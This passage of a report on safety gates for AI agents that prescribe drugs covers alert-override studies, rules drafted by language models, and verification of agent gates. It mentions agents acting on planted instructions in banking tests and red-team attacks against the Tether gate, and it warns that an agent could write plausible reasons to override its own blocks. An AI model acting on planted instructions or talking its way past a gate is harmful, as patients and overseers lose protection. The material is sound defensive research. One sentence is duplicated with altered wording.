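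If the sample represented all the overrides, hard versions of these rules would have stopped about 950 justified orders and 2,270 unjustified ones. Prescribers heeded the other 899 alerts. Even if all 899 were correct, about 23% of the blocks would have been false. Each practice would have had around nine false blocks a year, which staff could easily handle if someone were available by phone.

The estimate is rough, mainly because of how the researchers drew the sample. They included only prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts in three years, and took two thirds of the cases from the 25 who overrode most often. The prescribers they left out probably made about half of all the overrides. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 790 to 1,120 justified orders, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 289 cases came from only 35 prescribers. Some alerts called for a lower dose,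 so a hard rule might have changed the order without denying the patient the drug.

The estimate of 950 may well be too low by today's standards. The Boston software flagged metformin at a creatinine clearance below 50, and reviewers found 36 of 116 metformin overrides appropriate. Under the current label, many of the other 80 patients might be allowed to stay on the drug. If half of them were, the share of sampled overrides that were justified would rise from 29% to 43%, and the estimate would rise to about 1,390.

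Overrides can also show that a limit is wrong. When the FDA relaxed the metformin limits in 2016, it noted that doctors in the US and abroad often prescribed the drug to patients whom the label excluded. If every hospital had enforced the old label with a hard rule, researchers would have had fewer such patients to study, and the mistake might have lasted longer.

Cho and colleagues judged about 35% of overrides on renewals appropriate, but only two of 44 on new orders. When a patient has taken a drug for years without trouble, the prescriber has some evidence that it is safe for them, which is missing when the drug is new to the patient. A hospital could therefore reasonably make the same limit hard for new orders and softer for renewals.

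### What happens when prescribers ignore alerts

Most of the Boston overrides were unjustified, and some evidence suggests that unjustified overrides hurt people. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In one intensive care study, unjustified overrides led to 16.5 actual or possible drug harms per 100 overrides, compared with 2.74 for justified ones. For kidney alerts, the figures were 30.8 and zero.

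The kidney comparison rests on very few cases. The study covered 303 overridden kidney alerts, and 87.5% of the overrides were judged appropriate, so at most 38 were unjustified. It also counted harms that the drug might not have caused. If the rates are right, for every 100 overrides a hard rule would have prevented at most about four possible harms and blocked about 88 justified orders.

The share of kidney alert overrides that were justified ranged from 12% to 87.5% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Much of this variation probably reflects the quality of the rules. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the intensive care study concerned potassium and magnesium, which doctors there usually had good reason to give. An earlier intensive care study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), also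 found that most overrides were appropriate. Its reviewers identified seven cases of drug harm, which was more likely when the override was inappropriate.

 Reviewers there identified seven drug harms, which were more likely when the prescriber had overridden the alert by mistake.

Alerts seem to improve prescribing overall. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found better prescribing in 58. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most studies failed the review's quality criteria, and few measured what happened to patients. Seven found better patient outcomes, including one in which kidney alerts reduced kidney damage. In another study, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of antibiotics.

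Bell and colleagues count the warfarin trial among the eight successes because it changed prescribing. Their total of 58 therefore does not rule out some harm to patients from blocked or delayed treatment.

Alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to dismiss important ones as well, is a common explanation for ignored warnings, but a high override rate doesn't prove it. Fatigue is plausible in Boston, where kidney alerts made up only 2% of the 197,288 alerts that prescribers saw. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, and argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when clinicians override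 all types of alert at similar rates. In the intensive care study, prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older people, so they were evidently still reading some alerts.

An agent doesn't get tired of alerts, but the clinicians who receive its handoffs can.

### When a hard rule is worth its false blocks

Suppose a hospital has run a soft rule for a year and reviewed the overrides. Let *J* be the number of justified overrides and *U* the number of unjustified ones. Let *B* be the average harm from blocking a justified order, and *H* the average harm from letting an unjustified one through. A hard rule would stop both kinds, so it is better than the soft rule when

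U × H > J × B

With the Boston figures, a hard rule is better if 2,270 × H exceeds 950 × B, meaning that a false permit does more than 0.42 times as much harm as a false block. In the intensive care study, a false permit would have to do seven times as much harm as a false block. Hard rules for kidney alerts could therefore be sensible in one hospital and harmful in another. Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for kidney alerts that might harm patients, but a hospital should first review its own overrides for each rule.

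The harm of a false block depends heavily on whether another drug would work, so a limit that was once right may become too strict if the alternatives stop working. Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for urinary infections, works only if the kidneys pass enough of it into the urine. The UK notice *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* describes how the regulator reconsidered an older limit, a creatinine clearance of 60 mL/min. The regulator considered that bacteria were increasingly resistant to the standard alternatives and that broad-spectrum antibiotics can cause a dangerous bowel infection. The new limit is an eGFR of 45 for most patients.

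The length of the delay matters just as much. If harm grows in proportion to the delay, releasing a justified order within an hour instead of three days reduces *B* by nearly 99%. A hospital with a fast override can therefore justify many more hard rules than one where a blocked order waits over the weekend. The table applies this to four orders an agent might propose.

| Agent's order | Alternative | How long it can wait | Suitable response |
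|---|---|---|---|
| New metformin prescription, eGFR 27 | Linagliptin | Days | Hard rule |
| Metformin renewal, eGFR 29 after two years at 33 to 36 | Linagliptin, though the patient's diabetes is well controlled | Days, while the tablets last | Hard rule with a clinician override |
| Trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole for Pneumocystis pneumonia in a patient on warfarin | Usually less effective or more toxic | Hours at most | Urgent handoff to a doctor on duty |
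| Adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction | None | Minutes at most | No block; a clinician gives it directly |

Hard rules also seem to work better when they are rare. TechTarget's report on a review of hard stops mentions a study that attributed clinicians' acceptance of the stops to how rarely they appeared. The reviewers warned that hard stops designed without user testing are more likely to have unintended consequences.

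### Should an agent face stricter rules than a doctor?

One argument for stricter rules is that overriding a rule takes an agent no effort. The warfarin block changed doctors' behaviour partly because phoning a pharmacist takes time, so they had to decide whether the order was worth the call. A language model can write a plausible reason for every override in seconds, so it might always satisfy a soft rule that requires only a reason.

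In Boston, 25 prescribers triggered about a third of the kidney alerts, but their habits mainly affected their own patients. An agent serving all 36 practices would repeat a bad habit at every one. If a hard rule stops an agent from placing an order, a doctor can still place it, but a doctor who meets an absolute block may have nobody to turn to.

The reviewers in the Boston study identified the 85 justified overrides from the charts alone, so a model with access to the same charts might have recognised many of them. Doctors sometimes know things the record doesn't contain, but the study gives little evidence of this. All the prescribers in the kidney and warfarin studies were human, so neither study tested how well an agent would judge when an override is justified.

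One argument for giving agents and doctors equal rules is that doctors often override alerts without justification. In the Boston sample, 71% of their kidney overrides were unjustified. If that rate is typical, a strict rule for agents and a loose one for doctors may not protect patients much, because the agent would hand over the order and the doctor would override the alert as usual. The stricter rule would then mostly add delay. Doctors might also stop using the agent for difficult patients and place those orders by hand, with fewer checks.

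Agents and doctors should probably face the same limits but have different powers to override them. Metformin is equally risky at an eGFR of 27 whoever orders it, so two different cut-offs would be hard to defend. But the agent should never release its own blocked order, because it can easily produce reasons for doing so and nobody is accountable for them. Where no clinician is available in time, a hospital could relax the rule instead, but it should then accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong.

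This judgement rests on current evidence and could change. If a trial showed that an agent judged exceptions to kidney-related rules better than doctors did, requiring a doctor to review every exception would be hard to justify.

### An override that only a clinician can give

The record of an override must show who made the decision. In the Boston study, physician assistants entered 39 of the reviewed prescriptions. Cho and colleagues left these out of their comparison of prescribers because they couldn't tell whether the assistant or the supervising physician had seen the alert. An agent that places orders under a doctor's login would cause the same confusion on a much larger scale.

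The clinician should therefore sign in personally, on a screen that the agent can't operate, and the gate should check the signature against the hospital's staff list. The override should cover one order only. In simplified form:

```
function override_is_valid(override, order, patient):
    if override.signer is not a clinician authorised for this rule:
        return false
    if the agent could have created or changed the signature:
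        return false

    if override.patient, drug, dose, frequency or rule version
       does not match the order:
        return false
    if override.reason is empty or override has expired:
        return false

    if eGFR has fallen since signing by more than the rule's margin:
        return false

    return true
```

The metformin renewal in the table is for a man whose eGFR has fallen to 29 after two years between 33 and 36. The gate stops the agent's order and sends it to his doctor with his recent kidney results. The doctor suspects a temporary dip and signs a two-week override while the laboratory repeats the test. If the agent then changes the dose from 500 mg to 1,000 mg, the override no longer matches and the gate stops the order again. If the repeat test gives 24, the override lapses early, and the program that rechecks active orders alerts the doctor.

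Choosing a reason from a menu is not enough to justify an override. In Boston, prescribers most often chose "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", but reviewers judged only 58 of those 180 overrides appropriate. Prescribers who chose "other" added no explanation. Where the record can confirm a reason, the software should show the evidence beside it, such as the dates of earlier prescriptions and the kidney results at the time. The agent can gather this evidence, but the clinician should write the reason, because a busy doctor may sign one drafted by the agent without considering whether it is true.

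"Will monitor" is another common reason for overriding an alert, but Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirmed that the monitoring took place. The override screen could require a dated order for the relevant blood test before accepting that reason. For a patient who needs both warfarin and trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, the order would be for a test of how quickly the blood clots, within a few days of starting the antibiotic.

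Like any handoff, the request needs a named recipient, a deadline, and a named deputy who takes over if the deadline passes. The message should explain how to proceed if the patient really needs the drug, regardless of which drug the agent ordered second. An order in the wrong patient's chart should have no override, so the doctor would have to write a new one for the right patient.

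## Turning guidelines and policies into executable rules

A hospital that lets an agent prescribe needs someone to write rules for many more drugs than metformin. At DaYi Hospital, which has 2,600 beds in northern China, pharmacists checked every order by hand until 2013 and recorded the ones they sent back for errors. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2016) describes how the pharmacists turned those records into rules for 150 drugs. They could add a rule without programming by picking a drug, choosing one of 11 rule types, such as maximum daily dose, and filling in a value.

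The rules raised alerts that doctors could override. Over 18 months, they checked 2.7 million orders and raised 18,666 alerts, of which doctors overrode 15%. A single rule, on how much fluid to mix with the stomach drug esomeprazole, accounted for 44% of those overrides. The pharmacists found that many overrides of fluid rules were for patients with kidney or heart failure, who reasonably got less fluid. The rules couldn't allow for this because kidney results were stored in other systems, which is also why the team left out kidney dosing. If a rule kept raising unreasonable alerts, pharmacists could change its limit or switch it off.

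### Standard formats for clinical logic

A custom format ties the rules to one hospital's software. Shared formats have existed since the 1990s, and Lu and colleagues name Arden Syntax and PROforma as early examples. The main current ones come from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR.

Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses the condition itself. In simplified form, a kidney limit might read:

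```
define LatestEGFR:
  Last([Observation: "eGFR tests"] O
    where O.status in {'final', 'amended', 'corrected'}
    sort by effective)

define BelowLimit:
  LatestEGFR.value < 30 'mL/min/{1.73_m2}'
```

If the patient has no eGFR, `BelowLimit` is null rather than true or false, and the gate must treat null as a missing result, not as a pass. The language is still changing. In July, HL7 released version 2.0.0 for trial use with substantial new features (*Clinical Quality Language Specification*, 2026), so a hospital should record which version each rule uses.

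FHIR provides names for the data, such as `Observation` above, and a way to package the rule for sharing. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)* explains that developers can exchange CQL as FHIR resources. An older release, HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1 STU 3 (1.3)*, recommends separating the logic, the data it uses, and details such as the rule's version and evidence. A hospital can then change where it gets eGFR without changing the limit in the rule.

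CDS Hooks determines when a rule runs. HL7's *order-sign* describes a hook that fires when a clinician is ready to sign an order. The record system sends the rule service the full draft order, including dose and route. The service can reply with recommendations, alerts or links, as MITRE's *CDS Hooks* describes.

This arrangement has two gaps when an agent places the order. First, HL7's *Supported Hooks* ties each hook to a point in a user's work, and an agent that writes through the programming interface may never reach the signing screen that triggers the check. Second, the rule service's reply is only advice. The gate should therefore call the rule service itself and turn each alert into a binding decision. The same rule would then limit both doctors and agents.

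### One phrase, two rules

Whatever format a rule is written in, someone has to decide what the guideline's words mean. Suppose a drug's label reads only "use with caution in renal impairment". One pharmacist takes "renal impairment" to mean an eGFR below 60 and "caution" to mean monitoring. A colleague worries that 60 would catch too many older patients, so she sets the limit at 30 and takes "caution" to mean that a doctor should decide.

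```
function monitoring_rule(order, patient):
    if egfr < 60 and no creatinine test is due within 14 days:
        return repair("add a creatinine test")
    return allow

function review_rule(order, patient):
    if egfr < 30:
        return handoff("caution in renal impairment")
    return allow
```

| Patient's eGFR, no test planned | Monitoring rule | Review rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Allow | Allow |
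| 52 | Repair: add a test | Allow |
| 27 | Repair, then allow | Handoff |

Both rules are defensible, and neither is stricter for every patient. The hospital could combine them, but the label doesn't state that third policy either. A clinician with the authority to decide should choose a reading, and the rule should include the original phrase, the chosen reading and the clinician's name.

Pharmacists and doctors interpreted DaYi's skin-test rule differently. The pharmacists meant the flag as a general reminder to nurses that a drug can cause allergies. Many doctors read it as a statement about the individual patient and left it off for patients they knew weren't allergic. Doctors overrode 41.5% of the skin-test alerts.

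### A proposed runtime for clinical constraints

Zheng and colleagues, five hospital specialists and a computer scientist in Singapore, propose compiling only the nearly deterministic parts of a guideline into executable rules and leaving the rest to judgement. In their design, software turns each request to an agent into a plan of steps, with checks before, during and after them. The team sorts the constraints into six classes.

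| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Guideline indications and contraindications | No cetuximab for colorectal cancer with an activating KRAS mutation |
| Correct coding | A measurement must not carry the code for a disease |
| Traceable evidence | Each claim leads back to a record, a guideline section and a time |
| The patient's own history | No standard dose of a kidney-cleared drug below an eGFR of 30 |
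| Data-sharing policy | No combining of hospitals' records in ways their agreements forbid |
| Uncertainty and judgement | An oncologist may leave the guideline when no standard treatment remains |

In the main example, doctors ask which drugs could treat a patient with colorectal cancer. The plan fetches the tumour's mutations and the medication list, and a language model drafts options. If the draft includes cetuximab for a tumour with a KRAS mutation, a check finds the forbidden pair and the software logs a warning instead of recommending the drug. A final layer stores the evidence, the checks and any overrides for a doctor to sign. The planner checks several steps together, so it can also reject a combination that breaks a policy even when each step is allowed.

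Zheng and colleagues consider an override justified only if the constraint is a matter of judgement and a clinician makes the override, signs it and gives a reason. They treat an agent getting past a hard constraint as a system failure. The distinction is useful, but their examples suggest it is hard to apply. They class drug interactions as hard constraints, including "a patient on warfarin must not be prescribed a major-interaction drug". The Philadelphia trial blocked one such pair, and four patients went without a drug they needed. Zheng and colleagues also note that the same check might be mandatory in intensive care and advisory in an outpatient clinic, so whether a rule is a hard constraint can depend on where the patient is.

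Nobody has built the system, which Zheng and colleagues present as a vision. They suggest starting with one class of constraint on a real workload. Their paper offers a useful way to sort rules but no evidence that the design would make patients safer.

### Letting a language model draft the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to write them. If a model misreads a policy while drafting a rule, the hard-coded check will repeat the mistake every time the rule applies, whereas a model that misreads the policy while placing an order may get the next order right.

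In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate English cancer guidelines into answer set programming, a logic language in which a conclusion follows whenever its conditions hold. The model first listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with its source sentence and, on average, rated only 54.8% of the lung cancer translations as fully correct. Asking for the rules in one step worked about as well (58.2%).

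The model rarely invented content, and most of its errors were omissions. It dropped words such as "urgent", and it turned "offer a scan before draining the bile duct" into a rule that didn't mention the drainage. Results for pancreatic cancer were better, but when the researchers ran those rules on 20 patient descriptions based on real cases, the system missed 18 recommendations. Seven of the 18 were the same recommendation, which the system never gave to any of the seven patients it applied to. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors at this stage to the patient facts the model extracted, not to the rules. They consider expert review essential and the system not ready for clinics.

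*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a similar process that produces Python functions. The process discards any recommendation that a model can't express as a condition and an action. A hospital using it would need a list of the discarded recommendations, since they may be the ones that most require a clinician's judgment.

### NOMOS, step by step

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when a gate enforces drafted rules exactly as written. Their compiler works on customer-service policies in four steps:

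1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block this tool when...". It must choose the condition from a list that people prepared in advance. It does this five times.
3. Code checks every candidate against the list of available tools, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts support.
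4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and reports every repair and rejection.

The fixed list of conditions matters because, in earlier attempts without it, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked what the policy allowed.

The checks in step 3 don't need a language model. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. The code removed those two tools from the rule. A clinical equivalent would be a rule that blocks all tools until the agent has an eGFR, including the tool that fetches it. Other candidate rules required the customer's approval just to look up a flight, or tested a field that the tool didn't have.

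The airline policy produced 79 candidate rules, which were reduced to 10, and the retail policy produced 53, which were reduced to 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but 29 airline candidates and 7 retail candidates had structural faults. In a separate run with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors.

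NOMOS has two types of rule, which behave differently when a fact is missing. A "forbidden" rule blocks an action while its condition is true, so the action passes if the fact is unknown. A "precondition" rule blocks an action until its condition is true, so an unknown fact stops the action. "Forbid if eGFR is below 30" and "require an eGFR of at least 30" sound the same, but only the second stops an order for a patient who has never had an eGFR test.

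At run time, the gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the model writes that the customer has agreed, the gate ignores it. In a hospital, the eGFR would have to come from the laboratory system and the approval from the doctor. But a user's message may not be enough to show that the user wanted a particular action. In banking tests with planted instructions, one rule checked whether the user had asked for a payment, but it counted any payment to a known recipient as requested. The agent sent planted payments to known recipients in 8 of 288 runs.

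Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The differences in tasks completed could be due to chance, but the gains in the last row probably aren't. With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes, because the gate blocked 226 attempts.

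The retail improvement depends on how one interprets the policy's requirement for a customer's "yes" before any change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the retail agent without a gate completed 47.1% of tasks cleanly, and the improvement almost disappears. Under the same interpretation, the airline agent's violation rate without a gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

A result from security tests on a workplace chat system is more worrying for clinical use. One set of rules mostly limited the agent to acting on people, channels and links that the user had named. The rules stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.5%, because its job was often to act on something it had read. Clinical agents constantly act on what they read, for example when they order a test that a specialist's letter recommends.

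### Hand-written logic and a test on medical records

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, kept the drafting in human hands. They wrote security rules in answer set programming to decide which tools an agent may install and which calls it may make. The language suits conditions that combine several facts. The painkiller rule's dangerous combination would take one line:

```
handoff(Order) :- nsaid(Order), takes(diuretic), takes(ras_inhibitor).
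```

Their rules block sequences such as reading a private database and then posting to an outside website, even though each tool is acceptable alone. The rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but the researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules. Ordinary code and a language model with full instructions also got all 20 right, so the test is no evidence that logic rules decide better. The advantage of logic rules is that people can inspect them and get the same answer every time. As Ravindran and Deochake point out, most of the effort then goes into writing the policy.

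Neither NOMOS nor ToolGuardian was tested on clinical orders. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) report the closest test in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate Hong and colleagues' 88-rule safety policy for MedAgentBench into Cedar, a rule language from Amazon. They added some technical rules from Hong and colleagues' software and replayed recorded agent runs against the resulting rules.

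In the three versions of the ordinary, harmless tasks, the rules blocked nearly every run in which the agent tried to change the record (89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86). Mondl and colleagues treat this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones. In a hospital, an agent bound by these rules could place hardly any orders. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation, which the recorded agents evidently seldom did. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after the first rejection, so the replay can't show how useful the rules would be.

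### What a reviewer has to catch

The errors in these studies have close equivalents in prescribing.

| Error | What happened | Possible clinical version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | A cancer rule dropped "urgent" | A dose limit loses "in patients over 75" |
| Reversed meaning | A telecom rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allows them | A rule blocks drug-level tests while the patient takes the drug |
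| Rule too broad | A ban on changing cheap flights also blocked permitted cabin upgrades | A ban on starting a drug also blocks renewals |
| No rule at all | Two retail clauses led to no rule and accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations | Nothing covers patients on dialysis |
| Unknown treated as "no" | A cancer rule for patients without jaundice also fires if nobody recorded it | An unrecorded pregnancy counts as no pregnancy |

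Gupta and colleagues showed reviewers the source sentence, the rule and a plain-English version of the rule side by side. This is a good way to find lost details and reversed meanings, but reviewers can't spot a missing rule unless they also get a list of the source sentences that produced no rule.

A drafted rule may also be wrong when an exception appears elsewhere in the document. The airline policy says that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the drafted rule matches that sentence well, but a different clause permits cabin upgrades. The human-written comparison rules for NOMOS contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't expose it. A reviewer therefore needs to read the whole section and ask which patients the rule would wrongly stop.

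### When rules conflict

Many conflicts between rules can be resolved by letting the strictest verdict win. In Cedar, for instance, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. But two sensible rules can together make an action impossible. Suppose one rule rejects vancomycin unless the patient already has an order for a drug-level test, and another rejects the test unless the patient already has an order for vancomycin. The agent can then never start the drug. The system can solve this by letting the agent submit both orders together and checking the rules against the record as it would look afterwards.

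NOMOS checks whether each rule blocks its own release, but Yu and colleagues found that two rules can pass this check and still block each other. When two rules for the same tool require an order to be in contradictory states, NOMOS stops applying either rule to that tool. This keeps a shop running, but in a hospital it would silently remove two protections, so a person should resolve the contradiction before the rules take effect.

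Blocking an order is the strictest verdict a rule can return, but it can also be the most dangerous. Zheng and colleagues cite the US three-hour treatment bundle for sepsis, which calls for blood cultures before antibiotics. If the nurse can't draw blood, a hard rule on the sequence would hold back the antibiotic while the patient's risk of death rises. Missing the culture is less dangerous, though it makes it harder to choose the right drug later. The rule should therefore include a time limit, after which the gate sends the antibiotic order to a doctor as urgent, even without a culture.

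## Testing the rules and keeping them working

The sepsis rule could fail to protect patients in several ways. A developer might type 30 hours instead of 30 minutes for the time limit. The code might correctly apply a limit that the hospital set too long. Or the rule might work as intended while the agent orders the wrong antibiotic, which the rule doesn't check. A test that catches one of these failures will usually miss the others, so a hospital needs a different method for each.

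| Question | Methods | Example of a fault they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code match the written rule? | Tests at the limit, deliberate faults, paired cases, formal proof | The code rejects "30 or below" instead of "below 30" |
| Does the rule match good care? | Replay on past records, silent running, review by clinicians | The rule stops renewals that doctors had good reason to approve |
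| Is the whole system safe? | Runs of the complete agent, with independent review of what gets through | The agent gives dangerous advice in a message, where no rule applies |

### Tests at the limit

Coding mistakes in a rule like the metformin one tend to show up at the limit. For an adult who isn't on dialysis and is about to start metformin, the rule should reject the order at an eGFR of 29.9 and return a warning at 30 and 30.1.

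A developer can check whether these three tests are enough by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. This method is called mutation testing, and *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) explains its terms. Each altered copy of the code is a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if they detect the difference, and the kill ratio is the share of mutants they kill.

| Deliberate fault | Verdict at 29.9 | At 30 | At 30.1 | Caught? |
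|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reject | Warn | Warn | |
| "Below 30" becomes "30 or below" | Reject | Reject | Warn | Yes, at 30 |
| "Below 30" becomes "not equal to 30" | Reject | Warn | Reject | Yes, at 30.1 |
| The limit becomes 29 | Warn | Warn | Warn | Yes, at 29.9 |
| The line for missing results is gone | Reject | Warn | Warn | No |
| The line for dialysis is gone | Reject | Warn | Warn | No |

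The kill ratio is three out of five, or 60%. Two more tests would catch the remaining faults, one using a patient with no eGFR result and the other a dialysis patient whose calculated eGFR is 37.

Code coverage, a more common measure, counts how much of the code the tests run, but it can be misleading. Tests at 29.9 and 30 alone exercise both outcomes of the comparison, so a coverage tool would report it as fully tested, even though these tests would miss the "not equal to 30" fault. A kill ratio below 100% isn't always a problem. If the record stores age in whole years, changing "under 18" to "17 or under" has no effect, so no test could catch it.

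### Paired cases

When nobody has worked out the right verdict for a test case, a tester can still change one fact and check that the verdict moves in the right direction or, if the fact shouldn't matter, stays the same. Software engineers call the expected link between the two results a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) describes how testers can also use deliberate faults to measure the quality of these relations, by counting how many faults each one exposes.

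| Change to the case | Expected effect on the metformin rule's verdict |
|---|---|
| Creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL becomes 124 µmol/L | None |
| Metformin becomes Jentadueto, which contains it | None |
| A note claims that a kidney specialist approved the order | None |
| Creatinine rises, with no recent change in kidney function | The same or stricter |

A tester can generate thousands of such pairs automatically from real records. The last relation would fail without its condition about recent change. Suppose the 82-year-old woman's creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL yesterday and is 1.0 today. Her eGFR is 56, but the fall of 0.4 means that her kidney function is changing, so the gate sends the order to a clinician. If today's value were 1.2, her eGFR would be 45.2, but the fall of 0.2 would be too small to count, and the gate would allow the order. The higher creatinine leads to a more lenient verdict,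 even though the code is right in both cases. When a pair fails, the tester should therefore check the relation as well as the code.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every possible case, not just the ones developers test. Developers can use Lean, a programming language for this purpose, to write a program together with mathematical statements about it. A small component called the kernel then checks each step of the proofs of those statements.

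A hospital needs to prove that the metformin rule never returns "allow" or "warn" for a metformin order when eGFR is below 30. It can't prove that the rule always returns "reject" for these orders, because the rule hands over any patient under 18 before it checks eGFR. Much of the benefit of attempting a proof comes from having to state the requirement this precisely.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a verified gate for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. It isn't a clinical system, but it shows clearly where a proof stops. Tether handles each command in four steps:

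1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the files and holds back any network request.
2. It records what the command asks the operating system to do and translates this into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks each action against the policy and updates a confidentiality label on each file.
4. If the policy allows every action, it makes the changes real. Otherwise it discards them.

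In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because copying the inventory gave the report the label "sensitive".

Sistla and colleagues proved seven guarantees about a policy with 24 rules. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. Each guarantee covers every sequence of allowed actions, however long. The proofs use induction, showing that the starting state is safe and that no allowed action can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them because the proof checker's kernel rejects any faulty step.

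They also proved general properties of the policy language. For example, the order of the rules makes no difference, and adding a permissive rule can't undo a refusal. The order of the lines does matter in the metformin pseudocode.

All this holds only if several unproved parts work correctly, including the operating system, the tool that records the command's requests, and the code that translates those requests into actions. If the translation misses a copy, the file keeps the wrong label, and the policy allows an upload that it should have stopped, even though it was applied correctly to that label.

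Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation on randomly generated chains of file operations. They carried out each chain by various technical means and compared the recorded actions with those actually performed. They also tested it by telling an agent to attack the system. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which overlooked some ways of linking files, and in none against the third version.

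On recorded runs that Tether could fully trace, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). These results may be optimistic because the team had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. The team also judged that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other required understanding the content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent might write malicious code into a file it has permission to edit.

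Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, apply the same approach to tool calls, which is closer to what a clinical gate does. They proved that their code allows a call only when the policy permits it, regardless of what happened earlier in the session. The guarantee assumes that the gate receives accurate data, that every consequential call passes through it, and that the formal policy matches what its writers meant. In 72 cases, the unproved code that supplies the data failed because of the precision of a price, and the gate stopped the call. *Agenra* (2026), another verified gate, likewise assumes without proof that the policy was translated correctly, that the database queries are correct, and that the code carries out exactly the call that the gate checked.

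For the 71-year-old woman, a proof could cover the comparison of 27 with 30, but it wouldn't cover the query that fetched the 27, the dictionary that identified the drug, or the medical case for a limit of 30.

Proofs don't slow a gate down, because Lean checks them before release. Sistla and colleagues don't report how long Tether takes per decision, but they do report that recording each command's requests slowed their experiments. Checking a rule is much faster. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) cites Amazon tests in which checking a request against a Lean model of the Cedar rule language took 5 microseconds on average. Yu and colleagues also report decisions within microseconds for NOMOS, which uses no proofs. A clinical gate would probably spend nearly all its time waiting for the laboratory system.

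A proof is most worthwhile when a policy has many rules that interact over many steps. For a rule that only compares a value with 30, a few tests give almost the same assurance with far less work.

### Does the rule match good care?

A hospital can run a new rule over last year's orders and list those it would have stopped. Clinicians then review the list, much as reviewers in Boston did with overridden alerts. This test must use each record as it stood when the doctor placed the order. If a doctor ordered metformin at 9:00 and the laboratory reported an eGFR of 27 at 11:00, the test should apply the rule only to the eGFR result available at 9:00.

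Yu and colleagues replayed their draft rules on recorded runs of an agent that had worked without a gate. They looked at runs where the agent had completed its task, because a rule that blocks many calls in those runs is probably wrong. In their development data, one rule refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in these runs, even though the rule's code had passed every structural check. The same condition caused no refusals on another tool, so they could remove it from the first tool and keep it on the second.

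They flagged a rule only if it refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. One rule refused 83.3% and wasn't flagged, but its tool had only six calls in the sample. A hospital should investigate at a much lower refusal rate, for example if a metformin rule would have stopped even 5% of the metformin orders that doctors placed last year.

Replay is better at finding false blocks than false permits. Doctors already avoid metformin in most patients with an eGFR below 30, so last year's records contain few orders that the rule should stop. An agent may also make mistakes that doctors rarely make.

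Replay can also catch unintended changes after a software update. A deterministic gate should return the same verdicts on the same inputs, and Sankar and colleagues reproduced all 7,720 decisions from their live runs by replaying them. If a verdict changes after an update that wasn't meant to change the rule, the developers should find the cause before release.

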